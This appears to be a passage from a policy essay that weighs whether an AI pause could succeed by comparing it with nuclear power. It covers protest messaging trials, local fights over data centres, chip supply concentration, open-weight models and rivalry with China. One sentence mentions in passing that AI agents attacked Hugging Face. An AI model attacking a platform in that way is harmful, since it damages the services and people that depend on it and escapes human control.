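Sceptics inside the AI safety field think the trouble would start earlier. Anton Leicht, a researcher, wrote in his newsletter that a broad movement would be influenced by crude slogans and would confuse the debate with unworkable proposals. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist, told Transformer that he thinks many campaigners are badly mistaken about data centres' water use, for example. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest, replied that experts underestimate the public. She credits the climate movement's success to an agreed goal, limiting global heating, that very different groups could work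 towards. She is unsure whether AI campaigners could agree on one.

### Whether a pause is bad politics

A 2023 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum accepted that an AI pause might be good policy but argued that it was bad politics. It took opponents of new housing as its model. They seldom campaign for a ban on building, and instead defend something their neighbours value and support rules that each developer must satisfy. On this view, AI campaigners should ask that companies withhold any unusually powerful model they cannot show to be safe.

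One reader answered that nobody yet knows how to show this, so the proposal amounts to a pause. Another pointed out that opponents of nuclear power and GM crops had attacked the technology openly and still won. A third cited polling in which majorities supported both a pause on AI research (51% to 25%) and the milder demand of regulating AI as drugs are regulated (70% to 21%).

California's 1976 vote supports the essay's argument. Voters rejected the sweeping proposition, but the narrower law stopped reactor construction. Yet legislators might never have passed that law without the threat of the proposition, so the movement may have needed both.

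### Social Change Lab's trial

In March 2026 Social Change Lab tested which harms from AI make people willing to act. The researchers randomly divided 3,467 British adults among 11 arguments on subjects such as environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and extinction. They measured willingness to act partly by asking participants to sign a real petition for AI regulation, and more than a quarter signed it.

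Environmental harm moved people most and extinction least, according to Truthout's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally*, an article from Social Change Lab itself. Job losses ranked well down, though people mention them most often when nobody prompts them. Anger was the emotion most closely tied to action, ahead of fear and anxiety. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur, gives some scores on the trial's index:

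| Harm | Score |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The top argument scores exactly 100, so the index is probably relative. A score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people were willing to act, and the gap in actual behaviour could be much smaller than it looks in the table.

Random assignment makes the ranking more trustworthy than an ordinary poll, and the researchers registered their plan in advance, which limited their freedom to pick a convenient result. But Social Change Lab also works on climate campaigns, and its funding proposal, *how to mobilize people on ai risk experimental message testing*, lists the Climate Emergency Fund among its recent donors. The result also comes only from Britain. It dates from four months before AI agents attacked Hugging Face, so an argument about losing control of AI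 might do better now.

A second experiment also found that extinction ranks low, but its results on the environment differed from the first. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), by Trippenbach and colleagues, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children mobilised them most, while existential risk mobilised them least in every demographic group. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths and find exponential change hard to imagine. The low ranking of extinction therefore looks solid, but the best alternative is still in doubt. Separate work by Social Change Lab, which Transformer saw early, found that autonomous weapons do most to make people see AI as a threat, so the harm that worries people most is not always the one that gets them to act.

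Neither experiment measured support for a pause. Someone who signs a petition out of anger about water use may be content once data centres use less water. The entrepreneur hopes that such people will come to understand the larger dangers, and the essay cites an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which reading about existential risk made people worry about it more without making them worry less about immediate harms. This shows that the two concerns can coexist, but the entrepreneur's hope depends on concern about immediate harms leading to concern about existential risk, which Hoes and Gilardi did not test.

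### The fight over data centres

Environmental anger about AI is now directed at data centres. In a 2026 Gallup poll, 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, while 53% opposed a nuclear power plant. Majorities of Republicans, Democrats and independents opposed the data centres. Opponents mostly gave environmental reasons, including water, energy, noise and land, and complained that nobody had asked for their consent. A later Common Dreams opinion piece, *Most People Think Data Centers Are Creepy, and They’re Right*, reports that 75% of people would not want a data centre in their neighbourhood, but does not name the poll.

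Gallup's comparison of data centres with nuclear plants reflects today's opinion of reactors, after decades in which almost no American community has had to accept a new one. It is therefore weak evidence of how data centres compare with reactors in the late 1970s, when people were fighting actual plants.

Data centres suit organisers, according to Truthout, because each one needs planning permission, zoning approval and a water permit, which local officials can refuse. Opponents of reactors had the same advantage. Residents of Seattle sent the city council more than 96,000 emails before it adopted a moratorium, and more than 500 organisations from 47 states have joined the Stop Data Centers Coalition. In mid-2026 New York's State Assembly passed what could become the first statewide moratorium. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium in December 2025 to give democracy time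 to catch up with the technology, and a bill to impose one has since reached Congress.

A Dutch case resembles Wyhl closely. In February 2021 Meta proposed a 200-megawatt data centre on farmland outside Zeewolde, a town of about 22,000 people. The data centre would have used at least twice as much electricity as the town. Officials had negotiated for two years without revealing the company's name. Farmers, residents and Extinction Rebellion opposed the project together, and 20 activists occupied the council building shortly before the vote. The council approved it in December. But the state owned some of the land, and both chambers of parliament urged ministers to use this as leverage. Opponents did well in the local elections of March 2022, and Meta gave up the site that summer.

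Other campaigners make nuclear comparisons that are not about stopping sites. At the London march, Irina Tavera of PauseAI cited nuclear weapons as evidence that states can choose to cooperate. David Robinson, who had resigned from a safety post at OpenAI, said in October 2026 that the risks from AI were "much larger, for example, than a single nuclear power station melting down". Neither comparison would persuade a farmer who objects to the noise of a data centre.

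### Delayed and cancelled projects

The large totals in circulation combine blocked projects with delayed ones. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, reported that campaigners blocked data centre projects worth $18 billion and delayed others worth $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025, so blocked projects made up about 28% of the total. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* says that opposition stalled more than $156 billion of construction in 2025 and blocked or delayed a further $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The first-quarter figure is more than three times the 2025 quarterly average, but it doesn't separate blocked projects from delayed ones.

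These sums are also fragile. Project Jupiter, a single proposal in New Mexico, has an announced value of $165 billion, more than the total for 2025. Reclassifying one project of that size could change the trend. Developers may also apply in several places for a facility they mean to build once. A tally that counts a project again each time opponents delay it would also overstate the effect.

Delays can turn into cancellations, as happened with American utilities' reactor orders in the 1970s. But those utilities had too few customers for the electricity, whereas data centre companies are not short of demand so far. A delayed data centre is therefore more likely to be revived, on the same land or elsewhere.

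### Whether fewer sites would mean less training

A company that loses one site can usually look for another. Meta announced a large data centre at Talavera de la Reina in Spain in the same month that Zeewolde voted, though this doesn't prove that one replaced the other. Meta is also building a 3,650-acre complex in Louisiana with ten gas-fired power plants. The project's departure was a complete success for people in Zeewolde, but a move to Spain or Louisiana changes nothing for someone who fears a dangerous model, and a move to a country with less oversight could make things worse.

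Delaying data centres might still slow frontier AI development a little. If the industry's computing power would otherwise double in a year, and opponents delay a quarter of the new capacity, companies end the year with 1.75 times what they started with instead of twice as much. At that growth rate, they are about ten weeks behind. But if training the newest models takes only a fifth of their computing power, companies could protect all of that training and serve fewer customers instead.

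A national moratorium would do more, since developers could not simply move projects elsewhere in the country. But existing data centres would keep running, and their owners could replace old chips with more efficient ones. If efficiency doubled every two and a half years, a site with a fixed electricity supply could do four times as much computing after five years. Limits on buildings would therefore have to come with limits on chips or on training itself, which few of the local groups are asking for.

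Data centre companies can meet many of the local groups' demands by paying for their own power, using less water for cooling, muffling the fans or paying the town. Each settlement would take people out of the coalition. Reactor builders found this harder because they had no cheap way to remove the fear of an accident.

The better argument for the alliance is that it creates voters and officials who are used to refusing technology companies. The entrepreneur's essay cites the British case of Molly Russell, a girl whose death a coroner blamed partly on online content. Her father's campaign began with harmful posts and helped to produce the Online Safety Act, which places broad duties on platforms and lets a regulator extend them. The entrepreneur acknowledges that the essay's least proven claim is that campaigns against local harms could lead to rules on frontier AI in the same way. In the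 British case, the narrow harm and the broad law both concerned how the same companies treated the same users. A water permit gives a council no authority over what a company trains in a data centre, so campaigners would need to win a separate law for that, probably with fewer allies.

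## Where nuclear power and AI differ

The argument that campaigners can halt AI and the argument that AI would be overregulated both depend on AI being like nuclear power. Most of the differences between the technologies weaken both arguments, because rules too weak to stop an industry are also too weak to hold it back for decades.

### Fixed plants and copied models

A reactor stays where its owner builds it, and inspectors can visit it for as long as it runs. A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights. A trillion weights stored at one byte each fill a terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second internet connection can transfer in a little over two hours. Developers of open-weight models, also called open models, publish the weights for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that publication is irreversible. Sites such as Hugging Face can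 remove a model, which stops many casual users, but people who already have a copy keep it, and the developer can't make them install a fix.

Germany ended nuclear power by closing its reactors, but no government could shut down an AI model whose weights have been published. Phasing out existing AI would therefore be much harder than phasing out reactors. This matters less for a pause, which would leave existing models in use. An excessive pause would also harm people less than an excessive phase-out, since Germans lost electricity from plants they had already paid for.

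Heninger also lists remote work as a difference, since AI researchers don't need to work at a particular site. But he argues in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that most proposals regulate hardware, and that governments can prosecute people based on where they live. American law can also reach people abroad. Swiss police arrested football officials from several countries at the request of American prosecutors, who argued that the officials had used American banks.

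### Slow reactors and fast products

One of Heninger's readers thought governments could regulate reactors strictly because their benefits came late. A plant takes six to eight years to build and longer to break even. The reader argued that strict rules would have been harder to pass if a plant had taken one year to build and two to break even. AI companies can train and release a system within a year, and a successful product brings in money within months. Customers and shareholders would therefore feel a halt to AI much sooner than anyone felt the loss of an unbuilt reactor.

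Fast development also weakens the fear of overregulation, because the most damaging nuclear rules were those that changed during construction. Suppose new rules arrive at random, once every two years on average. The chance that at least one arrives during a project lasting T years is

1 − e^(−T/2)

If new safety rules arrived at random, on average once every two years, the chance of at least one arriving during a project would be 99% for a reactor that takes ten years to build and 22% for a training run that takes six months. The rate is invented, but the gap would be wide at any plausible rate. An AI developer can also often apply a new rule to its next model, while a utility had to tear out cables it had already installed.

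An AI model loses value while its release is delayed because rivals catch up, whereas a utility that waited for a licence paid interest but could still sell its electricity at the end. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot published in November 2026, matched the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 just 64 days after Fable's release. A lawsuit that held up one developer for six months could therefore eliminate most of its lead. Campaigners might find delay as useful against a single AI company as it was against Shoreham's owner, but a delay that applied to every company would hurt each of them much less.

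### Substitutes

When utilities cancelled reactors, they burned coal and gas instead, and most customers never noticed. This switch made the stall in nuclear construction politically tolerable, but it also caused most of the stall's harm.

For many everyday uses, the best AI models already have close substitutes. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that open models match closed ones on several economically valuable tasks, and that American firms are moving work to cheaper Chinese models. One developer estimated that an hour of assisted coding cost about $10 on a leading American model and less than 50 cents on China's DeepSeek. People who only want help with programming would therefore lose little from a pause. But those who hope a far more capable system will cure diseases would have to rely on human researchers and existing models, which opponents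 of a pause consider a very poor substitute. It will be harder to persuade governments that agree with these opponents to pause AI than it was to persuade governments with plenty of coal to do without nuclear power.

Estimates of deaths from the nuclear stall count people killed by air pollution from the fossil fuels burned instead. These estimates can't be applied to an AI pause, because relying on human researchers and existing models would not cause comparable pollution. The harm from a pause would be the loss of whatever the delayed systems would have achieved, which might be far greater than the harm from the nuclear stall or very small.

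### Demand and money in 2026

The companies that build AI data centres are in nearly the opposite position to the American utilities that cancelled reactors for lack of customers and money. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). They planned to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. Microsoft had cut its plan by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

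Demand for AI is also growing. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Google's cloud revenue rose 103% in a year to nearly $31 billion, and that the company could not meet all the demand for its data centres. The American nuclear industry was already losing customers when the strict rules of the 1970s and 1980s took effect, so its stall doesn't show that campaigners, or strict rules alone, could stop an industry with growing demand.

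The finances of AI companies have started to look a little more like those of American utilities, which had come to depend on outside investors before they cancelled reactors. In the same quarter, Google, Meta and Amazon all spent more cash than they took in. Alphabet, Google's parent, planned to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and Meta was considering raising $95 billion. The four companies lost $900 billion in market value on the day after they reported their results. AI companies are much more profitable than those utilities were, and a week of falling share prices is not a funding crisis. But if investors did withdraw, campaigners would face a weaker industry, and people might later credit the campaigners with a slowdown that investors had caused.

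### Rivalry with China

No rival gained militarily from Germany's reactor closures. The US government, however, argues that adopting AI faster will give the country a technological edge over its adversaries, according to AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry*. The institute thinks doubts about how well AI works undermine this claim, but a government that believes the claim will not stop alone. If the United States paused and China didn't, Chinese models would probably catch up within a year, and American firms are already buying them. Campaigners in a single country therefore have much less chance of stopping frontier AI than German campaigners had of closing their country's reactors.

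Rivalry should also limit overregulation, because a government that sees a rival gaining has a reason to loosen its rules. American reactor regulators felt little of this pressure while France was building reactors. But a treaty could make rules harder to loosen. The United States can relax its reactor rules on its own, but under a treaty with China it would need China's agreement to raise a limit on AI, unless it withdrew. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposed treaty with notes from 2025, treats withdrawal as a serious danger and warns of a country that joins, builds up its chip industry while a member, and then leaves.

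The United States has more power over Chinese AI than it ever had over French or Soviet reactors. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that American export controls, together with tighter rules on renting chips in other Asian countries, could widen China's lag from between three and six months to as much as nine. Zhipu, one of China's leading developers, has reportedly postponed releases because it lacks advanced chips. If China's developers depend on chips that America and its allies control, Beijing is less able to refuse a pause, though it also has a strong motive to make its own chips.

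### Where the harm would fall

The people who fought reactors at Bodega Bay and Wyhl lived nearby and feared a specific local hazard. If a dangerous AI system threatened everyone equally, no community would have that local reason to oppose it, which would make a national campaign against AI less likely to succeed. A successful campaign would also be less useful. A country that closes its reactors removes the risk from those reactors, whatever other countries do, but a country that stops training AI remains exposed to systems trained elsewhere.

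Because the feared loss may also have no limit, a level of caution that was excessive for reactors might be reasonable for AI.

One of Harrison's readers pointed out that people had used fossil fuels, ozone-destroying gases and GM crops for years before governments restricted them, and that waiting that long with advanced AI might be too late. Harrison agreed that restraint would have to come before deployment and thought geoengineering was a closer match for AI. Nuclear power was also in use before governments restricted it. Italians and Germans voted after seeing a reactor explode, whereas AI campaigners would have to win before the accident they fear most, with only smaller incidents to point to.

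### Permission to build

An American utility could not build a reactor without the regulator's permission, so government delay helped opponents of nuclear power. Getting a combined licence to build and operate a plant can still take almost a decade, according to the energy and climate news site Heatmap. AI companies need no licence to train a model, so training continues unless officials act, and delay works against campaigners for a pause.

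AI also has no regulator with rules to tighten, so the regulatory ratchet that Barnett and others fear cannot start until legislators create an agency or give an existing one the power to stop a training run. They could remove this difference from nuclear power with a single law, which would also give campaigners hearings they could use to cause delay.

### Few chip makers, few developers, large sites

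AI may be easier to stop than nuclear power in one respect, because so few companies make the chips. Economists measure how concentrated a market is by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the squares, so ten equal companies score 1,000 and a monopoly scores 10,000. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on weak points in the supply chain, applies this index to each step of making a chip. ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced circuits, which gives that step a score of about 10,000. TSMC of Taiwan does 90% of advanced packaging, which joins processors to fast memory, and its share alone contributes 8,100. Three companies make the memory, for a score of 4,174. One company sells 86% of the specialised AI processors.

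Fewer than 20 factories can make AI chips, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). If governments closed one, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests that inspectors could confirm the closure from satellite images and electricity use. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) proposes tracking every new chip from the factory to a controlled site. It presumes that a factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to build in secret.

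There are also few owners and developers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The sites are visible enough for outsiders to study. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers use for research, training and serving customers. But Epoch AI finds that a lot of computing power lies outside the top labs, so a government that watched only those labs would miss it.

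A halt to AI training would be hard to enforce for other reasons too. China is building its own chip industry, and developers could spread a training run over several sites or hide a data centre. Ordinary use of AI looks much like training from outside, a problem reactor inspectors never had. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports that methods for telling the two apart are still prototypes and demonstrations, and would need to withstand attacks by states. The few places that make chips also have a great deal to lose from a halt. TSMC earned 74% of its wafer revenue in 2025 from its more advanced technologies, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). Those technologies also supply phones and other products, but Taiwan would still have strong reasons to resist.

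The concentration of the chip supply chain makes a pause more feasible and weakens Barnett's claim that a long pause would require a police state, because inspectors could monitor factories instead of people. But it also makes an excessive pause easier to maintain. *The Closing Window* recommends that governments keep the supply chain narrow by restricting exports of chip-making equipment. People who expect a pause to outlast its purpose have good reason to oppose these restrictions.

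### Cheaper training and open models

Barnett's main reply is that the cost of training an AI model to a given level of capability keeps falling, so a pause would have to cover more and more people. Epoch AI's estimates show how quickly that cost has fallen. The scores are from its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

| Model | Release | Calculations used in training | Score |
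|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 21 × 10²⁴ | 126 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 66 × 10²⁴ | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 came out 33 months after GPT-4 and took a fifth of the computing to train. It is also a much better model, so the computing needed to match GPT-4 halved in less than 14 months on average. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, with about an eleventh of the computing, though Epoch calls its estimate of GPT-5's computing speculative.

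Some of this saving may depend on the expensive models. Many people in the industry believe that Chinese labs have relied heavily on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one, though several of those labs deny it. If the better models stopped improving, there would be nothing new to distil. The table is therefore better evidence of how cheaply others can match an existing level of capability than of how cheaply they could surpass it.

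Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones vary with the test. By Raschka's measure, the best open model on 3 December 2026 matched the best closed model from 93 days earlier, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of task a model can complete. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in hacking ability in October. These comparisons use only publicly available models, so open models trail the companies' unreleased systems by more.

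A pause that covered only the leading closed developers would probably let open models overtake them within a year. Governments would have to restrict open developers too, and so far the American government has not done so. It debated a ban over the summer and decided against it, according to Mozilla.

A limit on training computation also gives less protection each year, because developers can do more below it, whereas a reactor rule gives the same protection as long as officials leave it alone. If the computation needed for a given capability halves every 14 months, officials must cut the limit to a fifth of its original level within 33 months to keep the same protection, and each cut covers more companies and universities. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that chip tracking still works as the limit falls, since inspectors follow chips instead of individual training runs. That is probably true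 of new chips, but someone would first have to find the ones already sold.

AI might make enforcement cheaper. One of Heninger's readers expected that within 10 to 20 years cheap autonomous drones would let governments police large areas, and thought this made past bans a poor guide. If so, governments could enforce a pause more easily, but also keep unwise bans that earlier governments would have had to abandon.

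### Whether governments can tell AI's gains from hype

Heninger argued that policymakers don't know that advanced AI will be profitable: "They know that someone is telling them this." He was replying to a common view that governments will never give up a technology that promises to be so profitable. He compared the promises about AI with Project Excalibur, an American plan to destroy dozens of Soviet missiles as they launched, which proved infeasible. A reader objected that governments were putting AI at the forefront of their national strategies.

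Heninger answered by counting words in the British government's strategy document, which mentioned AI 15 times, cyber 45, nuclear 43 and climate 30. He thought officials might expect AI to add one percentage point to annual growth, and that few expected growth above 20% a year within a decade. An extra point a year makes an economy about 10% larger after ten years than it would otherwise be, while growth of 20% a year makes it about six times its original size. Heninger argued that countries had turned down other technologies with gains of the smaller size. His word count was weak evidence, since it covered one country and measured attention better than belief, but his guess about officials' expectations was reasonable in 2023.

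Governments are far more attentive now, as the White House accord and Britain's proposed Manchester compact show. American officials defend faster approval of reactors by citing AI's broad benefits to society and the advantage over rivals.

It is less clear that officials expect an economy six times as large. Fear of China would explain most of what they have done even if they expected only one extra percentage point of growth. Investors, who have more money at stake and better information, were unsure enough in October to sell shares heavily. So Heninger was probably still right in 2026 that governments can't tell how large the gains will be, but governments no longer treat AI as one priority among many.

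The more convinced officials are of the gains, the more reason they have to resist a pause and, if they have to accept one, to end it early.

### The differences together

The table shows how each difference changes the two arguments that people draw from nuclear power.

| How AI differs from nuclear power | "AI can be halted" | "AI would be overregulated" |
|---|---|---|
| Models can be copied | Weaker for models already published | Weaker, because people keep existing models |
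| Products earn money quickly | Weaker, because people notice a halt sooner | Weaker, because fewer rules change mid-project |
| Substitutes are disputed | Weaker where governments see none | Unclear: no coal smoke, but perhaps larger lost gains |
| Demand and investment are growing | Weaker | Weaker |
| The United States and China are rivals | Weaker for one country acting alone | Weaker, unless a treaty fixes the limits |
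| The feared harm is global | Weaker, because there are no neighbours to organise | Weaker, because strict rules may be worth their cost |
| No specialised regulator exists | Weaker until a law creates one | Weaker until a law creates one |
| Chips, developers and sites are concentrated | Stronger | Stronger |
| Training to a given level gets cheaper | Weaker | Stronger, because limits must keep tightening |
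| Governments now take AI's gains more seriously | Weaker | Weaker |

Eight of the ten differences either strengthen both the argument that governments could stop AI and the argument that a pause could become permanent, or weaken both. A supporter of a pause who cites ASML as evidence that governments could stop AI is also giving evidence that they could keep it stopped after the danger had passed. An opponent who expects China to ignore any pause has less reason to fear a permanent one. Cheaper training is the clearest exception, because governments could keep making their rules more intrusive and still fail to stop the systems those rules target.
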